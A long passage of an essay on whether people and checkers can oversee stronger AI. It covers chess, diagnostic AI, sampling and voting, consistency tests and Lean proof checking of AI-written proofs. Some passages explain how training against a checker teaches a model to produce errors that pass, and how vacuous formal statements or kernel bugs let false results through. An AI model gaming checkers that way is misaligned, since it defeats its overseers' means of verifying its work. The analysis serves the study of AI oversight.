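Even the last two figures overstate how often players outplayed their opponents. In the 32nd final, one competitor lost 13 games, and only four other games were decisive. In the 33rd, all ten wins followed the sudden death of Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion, and the ten players who had drawn all their other games shared the title. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) recorded only draws in the 34th final, which was 54% complete in August 2026.

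Jon Edwards won the 32nd final with two wins and no losses. Edwards (2023) admits in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. He had once been able to win through research. In an earlier game, engines of the time recommended a move that kept an extra pawn but led to a drawn endgame. Edwards found a rook move that led to a different endgame that White could win, too far ahead for the engines to calculate.

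Engines based on neural networks have since removed most such chances. Edwards thinks the remaining ones lie in long manoeuvring behind fixed pawns. Edwards tried this in the world final against Sergey Osipov, with a four-step plan to force one of Black's pawns down the board. The first advance to the square Edwards wanted took 37 moves. The next would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, long enough for the opponent to claim a draw. Edwards chose another route, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

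Thomas Zipproth, who builds opening libraries for engines, had independently named similar exceptions in 2017: very closed positions, fortresses that neither side can break, and some endgames. In other positions, a person's preferences can be a handicap. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, Edwards (2023) warns against playing a favourite opening that engines rate as inferior. Edwards gave up a "beloved" defence for this reason.

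In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) puts the share of draws in many correspondence tournaments at around 98%. Draw rates this high fit the second stage, in which people add nothing, but they can't prove it, because nobody enters an engine alone for comparison. And if perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most players now believe, a person who improves on a move that already draws still only draws. A finer scoring scale might detect such small improvements. Nickel announced a 78-game test of a system that distinguishes between draws, partly by giving credit for extra material at the end.

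### Medical diagnosis

Diagnosis has no equivalent of this list of finals, but studies of different tasks can partly replace one if ordered by how far ahead the AI is. The next table does this for the seven studies Campagner and colleagues analysed and for the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, which had the same design.

| Task | AI's lead over clinicians alone | Final decisions compared with AI alone |
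|---|---|---|
| Colorectal lesions | −4 points | +7 points |
| Ulcerative colitis | −3 | +4 |
| Spinal X-rays | −1 | +10 |
| Small-bowel lesions | +3 | −1 |
| Knee MRI | +4 | −3 |
| Bleeding risk | +10 | −5 |
| Electrocardiograms | +11 | −4 |
| Dermatology questions | +17 | −5 |

People tend to improve on the AI's accuracy when they start ahead of it and to lower it when they start behind. The dermatology experiment fits this pattern, as do the other seven studies and the wider record compiled by Vaccaro and colleagues. In this small set of eight studies, though, the harm does not keep increasing as the AI's lead grows. The dermatologists started furthest behind but made up about 70% of the gap by adopting the AI's answers.

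The AI made the clinicians more accurate in all eight studies, so a hospital that only compared its doctors with and without AI would see an improvement.

The pattern arises partly because both columns use the AI's score. An AI that did well by chance on a small set of cases would appear both further ahead of the clinicians and harder for them to improve on.

Deferral works differently, because the system chooses which cases the doctor decides. In the breast-screening simulation by Leibig and colleagues, a first-stage example, doctors still added accuracy. But the radiologists' verdicts came from ordinary practice, in which they read every kind of exam. Once a system clears most of the normal exams, radiologists see fewer and harder ones. They might read these more carefully, or grow used to suspicious images and call back too many healthy women, and old records can't show which would happen.

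A deeper problem is that the reference diagnosis can be wrong. If the specialists who supply it are wrong in 5% of cases, an AI that made no mistakes would score 95%, while a doctor who made exactly the same mistakes as the specialists would score 100%. An error of that size is as large as the biggest shortfall in the table. Biopsies and years of follow-up are more reliable, but doctors usually order biopsies only for patients whose cases already look suspicious.

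Most such comparisons also give the doctor and the AI the same image or written case, which leaves out whatever the doctor could have learned by examining the patient. The emergency-room decisions that Alur, Laine and colleagues studied suggest that this information matters.

### Which field is the better guide to open-ended work

In chess, people's contribution to a much stronger machine fell to nearly nothing within about 20 years of Deep Blue's victory. Human players have no information that the machine lacks, because the whole board is visible, and the rules make success easy to measure. Other tasks with complete information and a reliable way to check answers may follow the same course, and AI's recent results in mathematics suggest that parts of that field are already doing so.

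Open-ended work, such as planning a research programme or running a company, is more like medicine than chess. People know things nobody has written down, and competent people disagree about what counts as a good result. Human input should therefore stay useful longer than it did in chess, provided the work includes a way for people to pass on what they know.

Companies will also find it harder to tell when human input stops helping. Freestyle chess players noticed within a few years because engines entered the same tournaments alone and everyone could see the scores. A company can rarely run the same project twice, once with human judgment and once without. If it checks whether its staff do better with AI than they did before, it may well find that they do, long after their changes have begun to make the AI's work worse.

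## Spending more computation on a flagged case

If people cannot improve a system's least confident answers, the system can do more work on those questions instead. It can reason for longer, answer the same question many times and choose the most common answer, search the web, or pass the question to a second model.

The accuracy on flagged cases after the extra computation, *a*, replaces *h* in the accuracy formula, so overall accuracy changes by *d* × (*a* − *m*). A better model can raise *a* as well as *m*, so extra computation may still help after deferring to people no longer does, depending on why the model was unsure.

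### Sampling until the answers agree

The simplest adaptive procedure treats agreement between repeated answers as confidence:

1. Ask the model the same question a few times, with some randomness in how it reasons.
2. Count how often each answer appears.
3. Calculate how likely the leading answer is to stay ahead if sampling continued forever.
4. If that probability is high enough, stop and return the leading answer.
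5. Otherwise, draw another sample and go back to step 2, until the budget runs out.

*Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) introduced a widely used rule for step 3. As *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) explains it, the rule considers only the two most common answers and initially treats every value of the leader's true share, θ, as equally likely. After *v*1 votes for the leader and *v*2 for the runner-up, θ follows a Beta(*v*1 + 1, *v*2 + 1) distribution, and the rule calculates the probability that θ is above one half.

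With a stopping level of 95%, three samples that all agree fall just short, at 93.75%. A fourth matching sample raises the probability to 96.9%, and sampling stops. If one sample disagrees, the leading answer needs six votes to reach the stopping level.

Easy questions need fewer samples, which leaves more of the budget for hard ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) gives an example in which a system divides 16 samples among four questions. If each question gets four samples, the system answers only two correctly. If it instead draws two samples per question, gets matching answers on two of the questions, and uses the remaining eight samples on the other two, it answers all four correctly.

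### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is independently right with probability *p*. A vote of five is right if at least three samples are, which has probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

This comes to 68% at *p* = 0.6 and 32% at *p* = 0.4. Voting makes the more common answer win more often, whether or not it is right. The last column of the table shows a mixture where half the questions have *p* = 0.85 and half have *p* = 0.4.

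| Votes | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.4 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 64.6% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 64.5% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 62.2% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 51.0% |

*Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found that when a model answered a mix of easy and hard questions by voting over repeated calls, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of votes increased. It rose at first because a few votes are enough to get nearly all the easy questions right. After that, more votes mainly make errors on the hard questions more likely.

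With more than two possible answers, the right one has to be the most common, but it doesn't need a majority. If it appears in 40% of samples and no wrong answer appears in more than 30%, a vote over enough samples will pick it. If one wrong answer appears in 45% instead, the chance that the vote is right falls towards zero as samples accumulate, as *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) concludes that the accuracy of voting settles, usually within a few dozen samples, at the share of questions whose most common answer is right. That share is 50% in the mixture above, so accuracy peaks after a few votes and then falls towards 50%.

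Even when the vote picks a wrong answer, the right one is often among the samples. At *p* = 0.4, five samples include at least one right answer 92% of the time, but the vote picks it only 32% of the time. Using the right answer in the other cases requires a checker that can recognise it.

Voting is also least efficient on cases flagged for low agreement, because on a two-option question low agreement means *p* is near one half. At *p* = 0.52, a majority of five votes is right 54% of the time, and a majority of 101 votes is right only 66% of the time.

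A designer can estimate beforehand whether voting will help by testing the model on questions with known answers. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that for yes-or-no decisions, two samples per question are enough to bound the gain from any number of votes. Suppose single samples are right 60% of the time. If both samples are right on 36% of questions, which is 60% of 60%, the model must have a 60% chance of being right on every question, and voting will eventually get them all right. If both are right on 60% of questions, the model is always right on some questions and always wrong on the others, so voting changes nothing. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases.

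### Accuracy and cost in recent experiments

Most recent methods add a second sign of confidence, taken from inside the model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. When nearly all the probability goes to one token, the model is confident about that step.

*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepConf, a method that uses the model's confidence to abandon weak attempts early. DeepConf first makes 16 complete attempts at a problem and scores each by its least confident stretch of 2,048 tokens. The more aggressive version sets a cut-off that only the top tenth of these scores meet. DeepConf then makes further attempts and abandons any whose confidence drops below the cut-off. It takes a vote among the surviving attempts' answers, giving more weight to the more confident attempts,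 and stops when one answer has 95% of the weight or after 512 attempts.

The table compares this version with a single attempt and with an ordinary vote of 512, on two mathematics competitions for school students. The last column gives the reduction in tokens compared with the ordinary vote.

| Model | Competition | One attempt | Vote of 512 | DeepConf | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 69% |
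| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.8% | 77.6% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.2% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.4% | 64.5% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.1% | 97.9% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.8% | 92.0% | 76% |

Extra computation clearly helped on these problems, raising scores by 6 to 20 points over a single attempt. DeepConf used fewer tokens than a vote of 512 attempts, but for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME it still used about 78 times as many as a single attempt, for a gain of six points. Each competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and most of the differences between DeepConf and the ordinary vote are smaller than that.

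Selecting attempts by confidence can also favor wrong answers. When Fu and colleagues let GPT-OSS-120B finish all 512 attempts and kept only the 10% with the most confident endings, accuracy rose from 97.0% to 99.9% on AIME but fell from 92.9% to 88.9% on HMMT. They attribute such losses to the model being overconfident on problems it gets wrong.

Later methods have mainly reduced the computation needed. *CoRefine* (2026), which has a model revise its answer when confidence is low, used 62 to 286 times fewer tokens than a vote among 512 attempts and was more accurate in six of eight comparisons. *DeepLook* (2026) has the model branch into alternatives where its confidence drops. It matched or beat DeepConf in 12 of 16 comparisons with 87.3% fewer tokens, although its tests were too small to show a difference in accuracy. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) also branches partway through an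 attempt, and reports accuracy comparable to that of ordinary voting with 7–30% fewer tokens.

These results come mostly from competition mathematics, where every answer is a short expression that a program can compare with the others. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and *Early Signals, Strong Decisions* (2026) found that using confidence sometimes lowered accuracy. *DeepLook* also had limits on these questions, and its confidence measure sometimes gave higher scores to reasoning that was confident but factually wrong.

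### Doubt that computation cannot remove

Longer reasoning helps less with recalling facts than with solving competition problems. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models on factual questions without access to outside sources, varying how long they reasoned. For most models, accuracy hardly changed. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens with almost no effect on accuracy. The main exceptions were two Gemini models, whose smallest budgets had cut them off before they finished.

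Longer reasoning often produced more wrong answers, because models attempted questions they would otherwise have declined. With GPT-OSS-20B, 95% of the new errors on one benchmark came from such questions. In one case the model first wrote that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and ended up "fairly sure" of a wrong answer. This pattern resembles the confirmation bias of the people who researched GPT-4's answers. A system that measured only confidence would have counted the extra reasoning as a success because the model became more confident.

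Zhao and colleagues explain the flat accuracy with a result from information theory. Everything a model writes without outside help depends on what it learned in training, so no amount of reasoning or voting can give its answer more information about the truth than the model already has. Suppose the question is somebody's birthday, all 365 dates are equally likely, and the model has *I* bits of information about the right one. The chance of a right answer is then at most

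(*I* + 1) / log₂ 365

With two bits, the limit is 35%, however much computation the model uses. The same result is consistent with large gains from more computation in mathematics, where the question and what the model has learned may be enough to determine the answer, but the model still has to derive it.

A search tool supplies the missing information. On a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, the accuracy of GPT-5-mini with search rose from 41.2% to 53.0% as its budget grew, and its wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many tokens left its accuracy unchanged and produced more wrong answers. If only a patient remembers the missing fact, or only a doctor has observed it, someone has to ask for it, as in the example by Pugnana and colleagues.

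Some doubt comes from chance, and neither computation nor search can remove it. If the evidence supports a 60% probability that a candidate will win, a perfect forecaster would still be wrong about the winner 40% of the time. Taking a majority vote over many samples can hide this doubt. A model that gives the candidate a 60% chance may answer "yes" in all 100 samples, and anyone who treats that agreement as confidence would think the win is certain. The system should report the probability instead.

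Longer reasoning makes answers worse on some tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes a set of tasks built to show this, but it also reports that accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high as reasoning grew longer. The safest course is to try each kind of extra work on past cases with known answers and measure *a* − *m* before relying on it.

### Errors on which every sample agrees

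Agreement between samples determines both when the extra work starts and when it stops. If a model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time, its confidence looks high, so the system never flags the case. More samples would not help. If the model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.9, the first four samples will all agree on it 66% of the time, and the stopping rule described above will then return it.

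*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's standard answer is wrong and 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. As models improve, a growing share of their errors may therefore be ones that checking for agreement between samples cannot reveal.

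A score based on agreement did no better than chance at detecting self-consistent errors, which follows almost directly from their definition. Other signals were also weaker on these errors. For one Llama model on science questions, asking the model whether its own answer was true detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.76 and self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.63.

The problem persists in much stronger models. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from finance exams and company reports. They varied each question, for example by rewording it, translating it or reordering its options, then measured how consistent the answers were. The table uses their usual cut-off of 0.8.

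| Consistency | Share of all answers | Error rate | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or above | 89.7% | 5.8% | 60% |
| Below 0.8 | 10.3% | 33.7% | 40% |

Inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones, but correcting all of them would still leave 60% of the errors. In more than three quarters of those remaining errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question, so raising the consistency cut-off to 1 hardly reduced their number.

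The 23,170 answers come from only 800 questions, so the exact percentages are less certain than that total suggests. Some of the consistent errors may be mistakes in the answer key, especially where two strong models keep giving the same "wrong" answer.

A second model can expose some errors that the first model makes consistently. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5-14B did, according to Tan and colleagues. The newer models' errors overlapped more. Both models were wrong on 282 of the 4,264 items they both answered, compared with about 45 if their errors had been unrelated. A second model is worth consulting even when the first is confident, but agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems, as the correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's mistakes already suggested.

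### Testing confidence without an answer key

All these figures required someone who knew the right answers. Once a system answers questions that nobody else can, it becomes much harder to check whether it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

One option is to test how well confidence predicts correctness on easier questions, where people know the answers, and assume that the results carry over to harder ones. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. On a set of programming problems, GPT-OSS-120B was on average more confident in its right solutions than in its wrong ones. But on the problems it solved less than a fifth of the time, it was more confident in its wrong solutions. A designer who had tested only the easier problems would have wrongly trusted the model's confidence on the harder ones.

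Kong and colleagues raised accuracy from 65.7% to 69.7% by choosing solutions with a score that rewards low confidence early in an attempt and high confidence at the end. Their theory is that good reasoning considers several approaches before settling on one. But they needed known answers to discover the reversal and to test the new score, and the score may not work on even harder problems.

Another option is to wait and see whether a forecast comes true or a proposed material works. This gives real answers, but slowly. A tester needs about 300 answers rated 99% certain to be right in a row to establish with 95% confidence that such answers are wrong no more than 1% of the time. The answers must be to different questions, because repeated attempts at one question share its difficulty. By the time enough outcomes arrive, developers may have replaced the model. Some outcomes never arrive. If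 a judge jails a suspect because a model predicts another crime, nobody will find out whether the suspect would have committed it.

### Consistency tests

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed a test that needs neither an answer key nor an outcome. It uses questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even if the answers themselves are unknown. For example, the probabilities that an event will happen and that it won't must add up to 100%. If a model's answers break the relation, at least one is wrong, although the test does not show which.

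Chess engines are already far better than people. In positions without pawns or castling, turning or mirroring the board makes no difference, so an engine should give every version the same rating. Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In a test of 200,000 such positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%. An amateur who couldn't find the best move can still see that one of the two figures must be badly wrong.

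Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced its consistency failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. But a program that deliberately looked for failures found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did, so a low failure rate on ordinary positions may be a poor guide to the worst cases.

The language models of the time did much worse. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but in 10.9% of pairs the total was off by more than 20 points. In 78 of 1,560 bail cases, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused a suspect bail but granted it when the same suspect had a worse criminal record. Prompting GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite reduced the large failures on event-and-opposite pairs to 2.9%. But failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, so the model did not become more consistent in general. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning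 to Predict the Future* (2025) similarly found that training a small forecasting model improved most kinds of consistency but worsened consistency between an event and its opposite.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, and compared it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. Some checks predicted accuracy well across the forecasters in the study. Inconsistency on a check of conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from prediction markets. For the check on opposites, the correlation was −0.36 on questions from the news, so the more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The sample of forecasters was small, and part of the positive correlations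 arises because stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

A forecaster can be consistent and still be useless. For example, one that answers 50% to every question passes the checks on opposites and rewording. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, accuracy did not reliably improve. They have also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions about events up to 2028. These checks can expose contradictions now, but the forecasts' accuracy can't be measured until the outcomes are known.

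In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of removing contradictions from GPT-5.1's forecasts on 1,587 questions. For each question, they generated related ones, such as its opposite and a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. The table shows how each method changed the Brier score (lower is better) and how far the probabilities in such sets were from adding up to 100%.

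| Method | Brier score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained language model reconciles the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Move to the nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Combine ten runs on the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained model reconciles forecasts and their reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |

The most accurate method also used the reasoning behind each forecast, and it lost most of its advantage without that reasoning. When two forecasts conflict, their reasoning can indicate which rests on better evidence, which the numbers alone don't show. The first two methods both removed every violation, but one made the forecasts less accurate and the other more accurate. Yuan and colleagues had to wait for the outcomes to learn which method had improved accuracy.

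## Checking a flagged answer independently

If a system is still unsure after more computation, someone can test its answer with a checker that does not depend on the system's confidence. A checker is anything that accepts or rejects a proposed answer, such as software, an experiment, another model or a person. Checkers help most when checking an answer takes much less skill and effort than finding one.

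### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose a puzzle consists of a panel of 50 on-off switches and a long list of conditions. Each condition names three switches and a position for each, and it is met if at least one of the three is in its named position. Solving the puzzle means finding a setting of the whole panel that meets every condition. There are about 1.1 quadrillion settings to search, but anyone given one can check it against the list.

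Someone who could never have solved a puzzle can still be certain that a solution is right if a sound checker confirms it. This is the argument for letting a weak overseer with such a checker rely on a much stronger system. The overseer has to understand the question and trust the checker, but doesn't have to follow the system's reasoning or trust the system.

Mathematical proof is the classic case. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) recounts a 1956 letter in which the logician Kurt Gödel told John von Neumann that if a machine could find a proof of length *n* in about *n* or *n*² steps, mathematicians could leave yes-or-no questions entirely to machines. The question behind the letter, now known as P versus NP and still open, is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

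Whether an answer is easier to check than to find can depend on the answer. If a system reports that no setting of the switches works, a person has no setting to test, and nobody knows a short way to confirm such an answer in general.

### How much a passed check is worth

Suppose a calibrated system answers 100 flagged questions with 60% confidence in each, so 60 of the answers should be right. A checker that accepts 95% of right answers passes 57 of them. If it also accepts 5% of wrong answers, it passes two of the other 40, and 57 of the 59 accepted answers (97%) are right. If it accepts 50% of wrong answers, it passes 20 of them, and only 57 of the 77 accepted answers (74%) are right.

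The weaker checker clears 77 of the flagged answers and the better one clears 59, so an organisation that judged checkers by how many doubtful cases they resolved would pick the weaker one.

In general, if an answer has probability *p* of being right, the checker accepts right answers at rate *t* and wrong ones at rate *f*, then an accepted answer is right with probability

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

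The table applies this with *t* at 95%.

| Chance of being right before the check | *f* = 0.1% | *f* = 5% | *f* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99.9% | 97% | 74% |
| 10% | 99% | 68% | 17% |
| 1% | 91% | 16% | 2% |

The bottom row matters when a system retries a hard problem until an answer passes. Harder problems need a better checker because fewer attempts are right. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, a checker with a 5% false acceptance rate will usually accept a wrong answer before a right one.

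Training against a checker can raise its false acceptance rate. In the earlier example, the checker misses two of the 40 wrong answers. If developers reward the model whenever an answer passes, training removes the kinds of answer that the checker rejects and keeps the kinds it accepts. If training does this perfectly, the model's accuracy rises from 60% to about 97%, but the checker misses all the remaining errors. The false acceptance rate has then risen from 5% to 100%, so a pass no longer adds any information. On problems that the model can hardly ever solve, the same training mostly teaches it to produce errors that pass.

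A second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first misses. If two checkers each accept 5% of wrong answers, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept the same wrong answer only 0.25% of the time. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would be 99.8% likely to be right after passing both.

### Proof checkers

The best checkers available are programs that verify mathematical proofs. According to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the one most popular with mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. It works roughly as follows:

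1. Someone writes the statement of the theorem in Lean's language. The definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems, or from new code.
2. A person or an AI writes the proof as code. A proof on paper skips obvious steps, but the code has to supply all of them.
3. A small component called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails.
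4. Lean lists the axioms on which the proof rests, so that nobody can slip in the conclusion as an assumption.

Until recently, formalizing a proof took too much work for the method to be practical for most purposes. Hales estimates that formalizing the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about stacking spheres, took about 20 person-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, producing 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

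Formalizing can also expose mistakes that readers have missed. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the software company Succinct reports formalizing some of its own cryptography and finding an error in 30 pages of dense mathematics. One protocol had a slightly weaker privacy guarantee than the company had claimed.

The kernel's false acceptance rate is very low but not zero. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which predicts that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *N* with 3*N* + 1 eventually leads to 1 from every starting number. The disproof was wrong, but Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition, and the proof relied on that gap. The proof also passed a week-old version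 of nanoda, a separately written checker, which had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after receiving the report.

Opinions differ on what this implies about second checkers. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), written soon after the news, mentions that other proof assistants have had such bugs too. Its author knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialized in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, had caught all of them.

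Lean now ships with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent, under the supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner. Although the official kernel checked that proof, a false theorem could get through both kernels only if the official kernel were wrong about both con-leche and the theorem, or if the software that runs them were faulty. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a version in another programming language, Rust, that guards against such software faults.

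These precautions mostly guard against a danger that has not yet appeared in practice. As of December 2026, Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

A sound checker can let people confirm results far beyond what they can read. One example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof found with Claude. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, the proof came as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it would fill about 60,000 pages if written out for human readers. Yet the day after its release, the organisations behind Lean and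 Mathlib declared full confidence that it was correct. The hypothesis itself takes only a few lines to state, in terms mathematicians had long since defined.

Some mathematicians are uneasy about this kind of confidence. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman's essay in Proofs and Prompts, calls belief in a Lean-checked result basically an appeal to authority, since the believer has not worked through the argument. That is true, but the authority is Lean's kernel, a small program that anyone can inspect and many people have tried to break, which is a better reason for trust than the reputation of the system that wrote the proof. Friedman's point has more force for someone who wants to understand why a theorem is true, because the kernel's check doesn't help with that.

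### Whether the formal statement says what people meant

Lean verifies that a proof establishes the statement in the code. It can't verify that this statement is the one people care about.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. The code looks right, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

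A slip like that does little damage, because nobody can prove a false statement and the failure draws attention to it. A slip that makes the statement too easy is much worse. If the code required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would be true only because no such *n* exists, and Lean would accept a short proof. If an AI writes the statements itself, rewarding it for accepted proofs favours this second kind of error.

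In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts. Xena reports that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and that in about 38 of these the code never states the main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a 1960 problem in algebra, but the accompanying code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Readers who see Lean files beside a paper may wrongly assume that the files cover its main result.

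Reading the statement can itself be a large job. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its definitions take about 5,600 lines. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of these definitions carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's proof works, because a wrong entry in the list would almost certainly make the theorem false, and then no proof would exist.

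Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small audit in which a website applied Xena's questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

The written argument can also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof that a version of the equations of fluid flow with an added force can break down in finite time. They found that the formal proof in Lean did not match the written proof. They also proved that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often translations go wrong. The mismatch matters to anyone who hopes to learn from the written proof or reuse its argument, but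 someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the written proof, provided the formal statement is right.

People have therefore kept the job of specifying what to prove. In *Clawristotle*, a project that used several AI agents, a person chose the theorem, fixed the definitions and audited the final statement, and the agents did the rest. Succinct found that writing the definitions and statements was harder than producing the proofs, because an incorrect proof fails the check.

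### Three results from October and November 2026

#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The switch puzzle is a case of 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. According to *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026), the hypothesis held that the worst-case time for solving such problems grows exponentially, so adding some fixed number of switches would always double the time. On October 26, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the hypothesis.

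*A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an algorithm whose running time doubles less and less often as the number of switches grows. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. The result narrows the gap between finding a solution to this problem and checking one, but does not close it, since P versus NP remains open.

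Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude on the presentation but left most of the checking to machines. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the company's statement that AI models had compared the Lean proof with the printed one. Lean cannot make this comparison, and copies of the model that wrote the proof made it, so a misreading by that model could easily have survived. Novaknown also reports that OpenAI's formal theorem was weaker than the one it had announced, and that three unpaid academics recruited by OpenAI were running the only organised human review.

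The best independent check came from other researchers' simpler proofs. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that these were posted within days. People who find their own shorter proof of a theorem have to work out for themselves what the theorem means, so they don't inherit a mistake in someone else's formal statement.

#### VP ≠ VNP

The second result concerns the permanent and the determinant, two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. Both use every possible way of choosing one number from each row and column, and multiply the chosen numbers together. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half. In *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, Gil (2026) calculates that the grid containing the numbers 1 to 9 in order has a permanent of 450 and a determinant of 0. Computers can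 find the determinant of a large grid quickly, but Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no comparably small sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent.

Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP on November 23. It consisted of a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean, and Anthropic said at the time that no human mathematician had checked it (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*). Less than four hours later, OpenAI released its own proof, which used a different approach and came with about 440,000 lines.

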